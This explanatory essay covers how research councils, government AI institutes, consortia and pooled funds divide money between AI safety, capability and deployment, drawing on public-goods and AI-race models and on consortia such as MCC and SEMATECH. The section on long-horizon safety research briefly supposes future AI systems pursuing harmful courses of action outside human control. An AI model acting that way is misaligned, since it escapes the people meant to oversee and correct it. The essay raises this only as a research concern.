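# How public and consortium funding divides between AI safety research and near-term deployment

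## Who pays for AI research jointly, and what the money is divided between

Companies build most of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems and pay for that research themselves. Many parties share the cost of other AI research. Taxpayers contribute through research councils and government institutes, companies contribute through consortia, and philanthropists sometimes add to the shared funds. A body that spends money pooled from many parties is a *collective funder*.

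Collective funders divide their money between making AI safer, making it more capable, and putting it to use in hospitals, offices and schools. Critics argue that too little goes to research on keeping future, more capable systems under control, a kind of safety research that may take years to produce results. Others think the present division is sensible, or that private money already covers what collective funders leave out.

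### Kinds of collective funder

A *research council* is a public body that gives grants to researchers, mostly in universities. The United Kingdom has seven, all within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Taxpayers supply the money, the government sets the total, and UKRI divides it by purpose. Of the £38.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, the largest allocation, £14.5 billion, goes to research driven by scientists' own curiosity, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New ‘Bucket’ Funding Model*. Researchers then compete for grants, and expert panels judge their proposals.

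One such competition opened in March 2026, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) invited bids to run a laboratory for fundamental AI research. The UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* announced that Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, would chair the panel, so people from industry also help choose who receives public money. In June UKRI named two winners instead of the planned one, led from University College London and the University of Oxford, and raised the total from £40 million to as much as £60 million. Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

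The American counterpart, the National Science Foundation (NSF), leaves more to its own staff. Its programme officers consult outside experts who have no conflict of interest, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In December 2025, NSF lowered the minimum number of reviewers for most grants from three to two, and in some cases only one of them has to come from outside the foundation, according to McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*.

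A *government AI institute* does its own research and funds research by others. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers decide its budget, which is £66 million of public money per financial year, and the institute gives some grants to outside researchers. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, some of whom used to work at the companies whose systems they now test. *Our Research Agenda* sets out the institute's own priorities.

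In a *research consortium*, a group of companies, sometimes with a government, pays for research that its members share. In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the Generative AI Impact Consortium with six founding companies: Analog Devices, Coca-Cola, OpenAI, SK Telecom, Tata Group and TWG Global. Companies and faculty were to meet in workshops and agree on which problems mattered most. MIT researchers then submitted 180 proposals. Fifty-five won seed grants, and the founding companies agreed to pay for several more, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*.

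The members of that consortium were open about their aims. SK Telecom hoped to become more competitive in AI chips and data centres. Tata's representative mentioned privacy and algorithmic bias, but also counted faster adoption of AI within Tata's own companies as a measure of success. Vivek Farias, one of the consortium's faculty directors, welcomed the chance to work on problems where "our timelines align with industry needs". It is reasonable for companies to want research that serves their business, but this feature of consortia worries people who care about research that doesn't lead to a product.

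A *pooled fund* is a single pot of grant money from several governments, companies or foundations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors financed one called the AI Safety Fund. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages it and awards the grants. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists its board members, all of whom work for its member companies, so the fund's corporate donors also oversee the body that spends it.

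Funders do not always fit one of these types. NSF, a research council, announced $100 million for a group of AI institutes in partnership with Capital One, a bank, and Intel, a chip maker.

### Four uses of the money

*Long-horizon safety research* aims to keep future, more capable AI systems under control or acting as intended. The AI Security Institute's alignment team does this kind of work ("alignment" means making AI systems behave as people intend). The team is concerned with systems that might pursue a harmful course of action on their own, outside human control. In its view, no known technique is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The team starts by sketching a *safety case*, a structured argument that a given system is safe. It looks for steps in the argument that nobody yet knows how to support,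 tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an established field such as theoretical computer science, and then looks for specialists in that field to work on it. Nobody can promise when such a programme will produce results.

*Near-term safety work* covers testing, safeguards, security and standards for AI systems that exist now. The same institute does a great deal of it. Its parent ministry, DSIT, reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its testers check, for instance, how much a model could help someone plan a cyber attack, and whether the safeguards against misuse work. Companies about to release a model want these results because they can act on them within weeks.

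*Deployment funding* pays for putting AI to use. The UK's AI Diagnostic Fund, for example, has introduced AI to help read chest X-rays in the National Health Service. AI now assists with a third of them, or 2.4 million scans, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the average wait for a follow-up CT scan has fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. Deployment funding also pays for computing capacity and helps finance young companies, for example through the prize money in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

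*Capability research* aims to make AI systems able to do more. At the new Oxford laboratory, for example, researchers plan to develop learning algorithms that don't need vast central data centres, and to build systems, including robots, that can cope with physical surroundings. Capability research can be as slow and speculative as long-horizon safety research, so a patient funder may still spend nothing on safety.

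Many projects fit more than one of these uses. ARIA, one of the institutes in the NSF announcement, is led by Brown University and works on AI assistants. NSF wants the assistants to be safer, more effective and better at adapting to each user. An assistant that better understands what its user is asking for is more useful and less likely to do something harmful by mistake, so the same experiment could improve both usefulness and safety. Anyone adding up safety spending has to count ARIA's grant as near-term safety work, count it as capability research, or split it by some rule, and the total will depend on the choice.

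Funders' own headings do not clearly separate safety research from deployment. UKRI's AI strategy, backed by more than £1.6 billion, sets six priorities. One of them, "responsible and trustworthy AI", covers safety research along with work on bias, on explaining the outputs of AI systems, and on getting approved systems into regulated industries. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, groups several items from the British budget of autumn 2026 under "AI security". These include an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute to study and test AI systems, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weak points in the country's infrastructure. The centre belongs under deployment funding because it will use AI to address other dangers.

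### Public goods, spillovers and free-riding

The argument over collective funders leans on a few ideas from economics.

A *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Street lighting is a standard example. The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models, as open source. A laboratory in Seoul can use it without leaving less for one in Toronto, and neither has to pay. Published research comes close to being a public good, but a company can exclude others by keeping its findings secret.

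A *spillover* is a benefit of research to people or companies that did not pay for it. An NSF institute at the University of Texas at Austin worked on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. NSF describes that work as a key technology behind major Google products and the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. American taxpayers paid for the research, and companies and their customers shared the benefits.

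When a company decides how much to spend on research, it counts its own returns and ignores spillovers, the benefits that go to others, so it tends to spend less than would be best for society. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies this standard argument to AI. Its examples of research with limited short-term returns for any one company are cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

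*Free-riding* means paying less because others' spending will benefit you anyway. Suppose several AI companies would all gain from a better test for dangerous abilities in their models. Each might reason that if its rivals pay for the test, it can use the published version and spend its own money on products. If they all reason this way, the test does not get built, even though they all wanted it. Collective funders exist partly to solve this problem. Taxpayers cannot opt out, and a consortium can require its members to pay a fee.

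Economists also worry about the opposite reaction, *crowding out*, in which one funder spends less because another spends more. If a government pays for research that a company would have done anyway, the company may stop, leaving no more research than before. CSIS argues that public AI research generally attracts private money instead.

### The sums involved

Public money for AI is small next to private money. In the United States, public contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey. Private investment in the United States was fourteen times as much in 2025 alone, at $285.9 billion. Public spending has been rising fast, but it was still only about $5.9 billion in 2024.

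Most of the public total, $15.9 billion, was grants. In 2024, NSF and the health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health, supplied nearly four fifths of the grant money, so a good part of it probably went to using AI in medical research rather than to research on AI itself. Contracts, through which agencies buy goods and services, came mainly from the Department of Defense. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion of public contracts in Europe over the same years, $1.6 billion of it British, but had no systematic data on European grants, so the US and European totals are not comparable.

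These figures also depend on what is counted. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched US federal contracts for descriptions that mention AI. They found $7.2 billion of committed money in contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, nearly double what Stanford HAI counted in contracts from 2013 to 2024. Defence accounted for almost 99% of the contracts' potential value. CSIS counted only research and development outside defence and arrived at roughly $3.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. A national commission had recommended in 2021 that this figure reach $16 billion by then. The defence contracts are mostly for buying technology, so the CSIS figure is closer to what a scientist would call research funding. Neither source gives a separate figure for safety.

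How the smaller public sum is spent still matters, because public funders pay for early ideas that companies later build on, while private investors mostly back late-stage research and products. CSIS notes that federal agencies supported the first AI programs in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, long before there was an AI industry to fund them. These examples show that a modest grant can matter a great deal if it comes early. However, CSIS was arguing for a bigger federal budget, and its examples are all of capability research, so they do not show that public money would do as much for safety.

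Public grants also reach different recipients. Companies received 23% of US government grants for AI between 2017 and May 2023, and the rest went to universities and others outside industry, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Public funders can also choose to pay for research that companies neglect. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)* asked for research that commercial laboratories were not pursuing because it was too early or too risky. The $285.9 billion is the wrong comparison for such work, because a public grant of a few million pounds may be most of the money available for a line of research that no company funds.

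There are three views on how the shared money is divided. Critics argue that collective funders underinvest in long-term safety research for structural reasons that would persist under wiser leadership. Defenders of present budgets think it is right to fund deployment first. Others say companies and philanthropists already supply the safety research the world needs.

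## The argument that each funder leaves safety research to the others

Critics who call the shortage of safety funding structural apply to governments an old explanation of why companies spend so little on basic research, even though society gains so much from it. A country that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, so it has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

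### Why companies underfund basic research

In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson pointed to the spillovers from basic research as a reason companies spend too little on it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave three reasons why companies spend too little on research of any kind.

Research is risky because nobody can fully predict the results. A company can insure its factory against fire, but insuring its research against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. A very large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

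Companies also struggle to charge for what they learn. Arrow imagined elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for its heat resistance gains from the tests, and so does an inventor who later examines related metals. A patent system that made all of them pay would be impossibly complicated. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Even a perfect patent would limit who can use a finding. A finding costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so society benefits most when everyone can use it for free. But a company that gives its findings away earns nothing from them.

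Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, because its results mostly feed into other research. Such results are hard to value and even harder to charge for. He concluded that a government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, should pay. He also cited the economist Charles Hitch's warning that governments tend to avoid risky inventions too.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from making things up, because a company that solved this would have a large advantage over its competitors. They have less commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing something that may never happen brings no dependable advantage, especially to a start-up that must show fast revenue growth. Some of the necessary research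 would also be exploratory, with large upfront costs and results that rivals could use.

Trout's evidence is weaker than the theory. It includes news reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. The survey measures opinions and is weak evidence of how much companies spend. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article proposes compulsory insurance.

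Nelson came to think that the original theory was too simple. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) writes that scientists do much of their "basic" research with practical problems in mind, and he gives computer science as one example. Companies may therefore have more use for such research, and more reason to fund it, than the theory suggests. Nelson still wanted basic findings to stay public, because technology advances fastest when many people can try out competing ideas.

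### Why governments may do the same

A government can correct companies' underinvestment in safety research because it counts benefits to anyone in the country, but it has less reason to count benefits to people abroad. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the country that develops a safety measure pays for it, while others may share the gains.

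Suppose a government can afford one of two projects, each costing £10 million. A safety project would bring benefits worth £80 million, shared equally by ten countries, so the country funding it would receive £8 million. A deployment project would bring benefits worth £20 million, all of them at home. A government that looks only at home benefits will choose deployment, even though the safety project is worth four times as much to the world. It would turn down the safety project even if there were no alternative, because its £8 million share is less than the cost.

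A simple model shows how large the shortage could be. In it, N funders each decide how much to give to safety research, and all of them benefit from the total, G. Each funder values that total at a√G, where a measures how much the funder cares about the research. The square root means each extra pound helps a little less than the one before. Each funder pays only for its own contribution.

When the total is G, one more pound makes the research worth a/(2√G) more to each funder. A funder acting alone stops giving when this gain has fallen to one pound, the cost of giving:

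a/(2√G) = 1, so G = (a/2)²

If the funders decided together, they would count the gain to all N of them:

N × a/(2√G) = 1, so G = (Na/2)²

With ten funders and a = 10, the total is 25 when each acts alone and 2,500 when they decide together.

Every funder would prefer a total of 2,500 to a total of 25, because if they split the cost equally, each comes out 250 ahead instead of 47.5. But an agreement to spend 2,500 would be fragile, because if nine funders pay their 250 each, the tenth can pay nothing and come out 474 ahead instead of 250.

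More funders would not raise the total. With twenty, it would still be 25, although the best total would rise to 10,000. If one funder gives a pound more, that doesn't help much either, because the others do best by cutting their combined giving by a pound, which is an extreme case of crowding out.

The gap is smaller when extra money loses its value faster, as it does with a logarithm compared with a square root. If each of N funders values a total of G at a·ln G, one more pound is worth a/G to each of them, so the total is a when each funder acts alone and Na when they decide together. The gap shrinks further if safety research can only reduce a limited loss, such as a loss of a/G. The table uses ten funders and a = 10.

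| What the total G is worth to each funder | Total when each acts alone | Best total for all ten | Best total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√G | 25 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 10·ln G | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A loss of 10/G | about 3.2 | 10 | about 3.2 |

Nobody knows which of the three curves describes AI safety research. The funders spend too little under all of them, but the right amount might be three times what they spend or, if the square-root curve is correct, a hundred times.

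The model also assumes that funders are purely selfish, which people often aren't. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) starts from the observation that people free-ride on public goods far less than the traditional theory predicts. The UK pays for the AI Security Institute and gives away the institute's testing software. This is compatible with the model, in which somebody still pays something, but it shows that one government finds this work worth paying for even when others can use it for free.

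### When one discovery is enough

The discussion so far has treated every contribution as adding to a common total. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes public goods that don't work this way. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. If several countries try to deflect an asteroid, one successful attempt saves them all. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest contribution counts. A sea wall around a low island protects everyone only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

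Free-riding should be worst with best-shot goods, because everyone can hope that someone else will launch the rocket. With a sea wall, a landowner who neglects his stretch floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he has good reason to keep up with his neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in experiments where people contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported them.

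Discovering an alignment method looks like a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory has published a reliable method, a second gains little by finding it again. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in this group, and suggest concentrating resources on such problems.

A large country might pay for a discovery by itself if its own gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a method costs £1 billion to find and is worth £300 million to each of ten countries. No country will pay for it alone, although together they would gain £3 billion. If the method were worth £1.2 billion to one of them, that country would pay and the others would, unfairly, get it for free. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever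 others do.

A large funder also narrows the gap when contributions add up. Suppose one funder values a total of G at 90√G and nine others value it at 10√G each. The large funder gives 2,025 and the others give nothing. The best total for all ten is 8,100, so the large funder provides a quarter of it without any agreement, compared with the 1% that ten equal funders provided in the earlier example. The case for a severe shortage is weaker if a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States, has much more at stake than others.

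The search for a method is less like deflecting an asteroid, because nobody knows which approach will work. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones. If each approach independently has a 10% chance of success, trying ten gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The nine additional projects are useful even though the world needs only one success, so one generous funder backing a favourite approach is a poor substitute for ten funders backing different ones.

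Using the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because if one developer ignores it and loses control of a powerful system, people everywhere may suffer, however careful the other developers were. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them. A collective funder that had paid for an excellent method might do more good by helping the least careful developers use it than by paying for a better one.

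### What rivalry adds

Free-riding explains why a government might prefer deployment to safety research, but not why it would prefer capability research to safety research. Other countries can also use published capability research, such as the Texas work on diffusion models, so by the same reasoning governments would underfund it too.

Rivalry may explain the difference. A government can hope to gain a military or commercial lead by making its country's AI more capable, at least until others catch up, and two rivals may both spend heavily on capability research just to stay level. Safety knowledge gives no such lead if everyone has it.

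*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

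Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when these effects balance:

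s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk when nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everyone knows every team's capability, because a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against many others.

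Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified the finding about information. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, they modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology and found that learning about rivals had two opposing effects on the risk.

In the 2013 model, a team gives up speed whenever it takes precautions, but there is no research budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of funding because its companies split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same resources are divided among more companies, more of the total goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous.

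When more than a certain number of companies compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap using a different kind of model, and proposes making companies liable for harm to deter unsafe releases.

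In the 2026 model, extra money for companies always brings AGI sooner. With only a few companies it also makes AGI safer, because they can afford to spend more on both safety and speed, but with many companies it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that wanted more safety research could therefore do harm by subsidising a crowded industry without conditions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, partly by encouraging private companies to slow down, a result that supporters of an international safety project could cite.

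Paying for safety research might make AI less dangerous without persuading anyone to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are slightly ahead of the research and both race if they are further ahead. Under one assumption about how the danger grows, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

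The models disagree about whether competition is harmful. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studied players whose combined activity might cross an unknown and fatal threshold. Having at least two competitors created the danger, but adding more made them less reckless. Polborn's 2026 paper used different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can make companies release AI too early, or wait too long while a rival takes the risk of trying it out.

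A more basic objection is that countries may be wrong to think racing is in their interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing exaggerate the benefits of winning and neglect the dangers, and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Governments that believe they must race will still spend accordingly, but if the paper is right, their rivalry is partly a mistake they could correct, and critics are wrong to treat it as a fixed part of the system.

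These models show that sensible actors could underfund safety, and under what conditions. None of them measures what governments or companies actually do.

### How well AI safety fits the public-good label

The argument about governments depends on safety research being a *global* public good, one that people in every country can use. Blomquist and 15 co-authors, from institutions that include Oxford, Cambridge and Tsinghua, gave this idea qualified support. Safety knowledge often fits the description well, partly because AI researchers tend to publish their work, but the computing power, money and skilled people needed to produce it do not, because one project's use of them leaves less for others.

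The main difficulty is that safety and capability research overlap. Blomquist and colleagues list some safety work that is separable from capability research, such as tools that detect harmful content, test procedures, incident response plans, and ways to shut a system down. They consider technical alignment research and methods for supervising advanced AI much harder to separate. Interpretability research, for example, could help people both supervise a model and build more powerful ones.

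This complicates the critics' argument, because much of the work that is easy to separate is near-term safety work, while alignment is central to long-horizon safety research. If an alignment method also makes AI more useful, companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Trout's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Companies have refined this technique extensively and still rely on it. The free-riding argument is strongest for research that would matter only to systems nobody has built yet, because that research cannot improve current products.

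The overlap can also make the shortage worse. A government that fears a rival may keep a safety advance secret if the advance could also improve the rival's AI. Other countries then lose the benefit and may have to pay to repeat the research.

Blomquist and colleagues also had political worries about the label. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Poorer countries could see safety rules as a barrier to their own development. Companies might invest less in safety research if they had to pay for it and then give the results away. They therefore want international effort to go to problems that no single organisation can solve, and see little point in negotiating over a safety measure that one company could adopt alone.

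## The argument that shared research bodies favour quick results

Free-riding can leave collective funders with too little money for safety research. Critics add that these funders tend to spend the money they have on projects that produce quick results, even when the funders' leaders believe in slower research. The critics blame the incentives of the companies that contribute money, the reviewers who choose projects and the politicians who set public budgets.

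### What members will pay for

Suppose a consortium can afford one of two projects that cost the same. Project A has an 80% chance of producing benefits worth £3 million in two years. Project B has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth £100 million in fifteen years. To compare them, an economist multiplies each payoff by its probability and then discounts it, because a benefit in the distant future is worth less than the same benefit now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, in millions of pounds:

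A: 0.8 × 3 / 1.05² ≈ 2.2

B: 0.1 × 100 / 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 4.8

Project B is worth more than twice as much to society as Project A. But one member of the consortium might capture half of A's benefits, because A would produce a tool that suits the member's products, and only a tenth of B's, because B would produce basic knowledge that anyone could use. A is then worth about £1.1 million to that member and B about £0.5 million, so it prefers A. It would prefer B only if it could capture more than about 23% of B's benefits.

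A member that may leave the consortium has another reason to prefer A. If a company would capture all the benefits of either project, but has a 10% chance of leaving each year and gets nothing after it leaves, A is worth £1.8 million to it and B only £1.0 million. The manager who has to defend the membership fee at the next renewal also has reason to prefer A, because A may have produced results by then and B almost certainly won't have.

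These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. B is the better project for society only if its chance of success is above about 4.5%. Nobody can estimate the odds of a fifteen-year research project succeeding that precisely, so a member who votes for A may simply doubt that B will work.

### How funders choose and check projects

Funders often set milestones, which are results that researchers promise to reach by certain dates. Milestones protect a funder from paying for years of aimless work, and they suit Project A, whose researchers can promise a prototype within a year. After three years, the researchers on Project B may have only a list of failed approaches, which could be valuable to other scientists but looks bad in a progress report. A sensible researcher might therefore propose a smaller project that is more likely to succeed.

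Better measures of progress would help but are hard to find. In *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), the General Accounting Office, which audited US federal spending for Congress, said it had found no single indicator that adequately captures the results of research. Research can take many years to produce a benefit, and even then it is hard to show that early government money caused it. Congress was nevertheless pressing every agency to prove that it spent taxpayers' money well.

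Reviewers may also mark down unusual ideas before a project starts. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

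Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. A librarian gave each proposal an average of about 12 keywords, and the researchers calculated what fraction of the possible pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal to try a well-known drug on a disease it already treats would score low, while one that brought in a technique from an unrelated field would score high.

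The penalty for novelty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. A straight-line estimate, which fits this pattern poorly, puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, after adjusting for the author's publication record, the topic and the format of the proposal.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of roughly one point between the least and most close. This result is more secure than the novelty result, because the organisers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. The novelty estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for proposals from inside the school, whose authors' records the researchers could check. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals produce worse results on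 average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

The experiment is some evidence that expert panels avoid strange ideas, but a project can be slow without being strange. The AI Security Institute restates alignment problems in the terms of established fields, which might make its projects look less odd to reviewers from those fields, although these reviewers might also spot the projects' faults more quickly.

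### What elected governments want to show

A minister who funds research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet will probably have left office before anybody knows whether it worked. A project to shorten waits for hospital scans could produce something to announce before the next election. Voters can easily recognise a shorter wait as an achievement, but they are less likely to notice progress in the safety research.

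Lobbying also favours quick results. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has more at stake. If three companies would share the £3 million from Project A, each stands to gain £1 million and might reasonably hire a lobbyist. The £100 million from Project B, shared among 50 million people, would give each person £2, which is little reason even to write a letter. The companies that would sell computing capacity or hospital software to a government know they would benefit, and many already pay for a trade association. Most of the people whom long-horizon safety research would protect have never heard of it, including some who haven't been born yet.

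American energy research offers some evidence. In the late 1990s, *Research Support for the Power Industry*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, blamed interest-group politics for the Department of Energy's difficulty in sustaining basic research, and warned that long-term work with widely spread benefits was especially at risk. Such work had to compete with nuclear warhead maintenance and the cleanup of contaminated land under a single spending cap. The writers wanted Congress to make energy companies pay for basic research, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the public budget.

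The department's funding for electricity research rose by about 15% between 1993 and 1995 and then fell by about 30% by 1998, according to GAO. GAO attributed the fall mainly to Congress's attempt to shrink the whole federal budget, so the fall is weak evidence of a bias against slow research. Still, cuts like these harm a fifteen-year project more than a two-year one.

Governments do sometimes fund slow research on a large scale. The same article in Issues in Science and Technology credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with basically creating academic computer science through large, sustained investments at a few universities. In Britain, UKRI has a large budget for curiosity-driven research. In both cases officials or scientists choose the projects instead of politicians, which may be why electoral pressure has less effect.

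### MCC and its impatient members

Three older American consortia show how these pressures affected research bodies funded by companies. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) began as the most ambitious. Ten computer and chip companies formed it in the early 1980s because they feared Japanese competition, especially a Japanese plan to build a computer that would approximate human thought. Multinational Monitor (1984) described MCC's purpose as long-term basic research, with a projected budget of $50 million to $100 million a year.

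Each founding member of MCC paid an entry fee of $500,000 and then subscribed separately to the projects it wanted, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. A company could therefore cut its spending on research it didn't value without leaving. Under the first chief executive, Bob Inman, this caused little trouble. Projects were long-term, and researchers felt little pressure to produce anything they could sell.

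By 1987 or 1988, MCC's members had started seriously questioning what they were getting for their money, according to Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994). Leonard Weisberg, a vice president at Honeywell, complained to Texas Monthly that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it. He said MCC's researchers had wonderful ideas but "couldn't tell you what they would have by the end of the year". Grant Dove, who had replaced Inman in 1986, shortened the timetables of many projects and reorganised the work around members' needs.

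After another change of leadership in 1990, MCC tried to earn a return by turning its research into new companies. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* reported that MCC later decided this had drawn too much attention away from the underlying research, and went back to collaborative projects.

MCC is a strong example of the impatience that critics see in consortium members, but it had other problems too. Its founders had invested heavily in mainframe computers, and that business was collapsing. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, told Texas Monthly that companies probably found it easier to cut back on the consortium than to lay off their own employees.

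MCC also made some bad technical choices. Between 1985 and 1988, 70% of its programs for computer-aided chip design used LISP, a programming language that none of its members ever adopted. Even good research often failed to reach anyone who could use it. The founders had expected members to lend MCC their researchers, who would later bring the results back, but companies wouldn't lend their best people. Inman hired about 90% of his researchers from elsewhere, and their reports went largely unread. Even patient members therefore had good reason to complain.

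MCC did keep funding at least one very long-term project. In 1984 it began supporting Cyc, which aimed to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of things that people take for granted. MCC was still funding Cyc ten years later, although commercial companies almost never supported research that risky. Today's language models learn much of this everyday knowledge from ordinary text instead, so even a patient funder can back an approach that others overtake.

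### SEMATECH and the disputed $300 million

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", had more practical aims from the start. Fourteen American chip makers formed it in 1987 to improve how they made chips, and the US government paid almost half of its budget of about $200 million a year. One early priority was to narrow the circuit lines on a chip, in stages, from 0.80 to 0.25 thousandths of a millimetre.

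Sematech's funding rule was stricter than MCC's. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

Around 1990, SEMATECH began to spend much more on the companies that supply chip-making equipment, to strengthen the American supply industry. Its spending on projects with these suppliers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving cash to equipment companies.

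The departing members wanted research that they could use themselves, as critics would expect. But SEMATECH moved instead towards research on equipment, which had larger spillovers because other chip makers could eventually buy the improved equipment. SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling it to non-members, but suspended this rule in late 1991.

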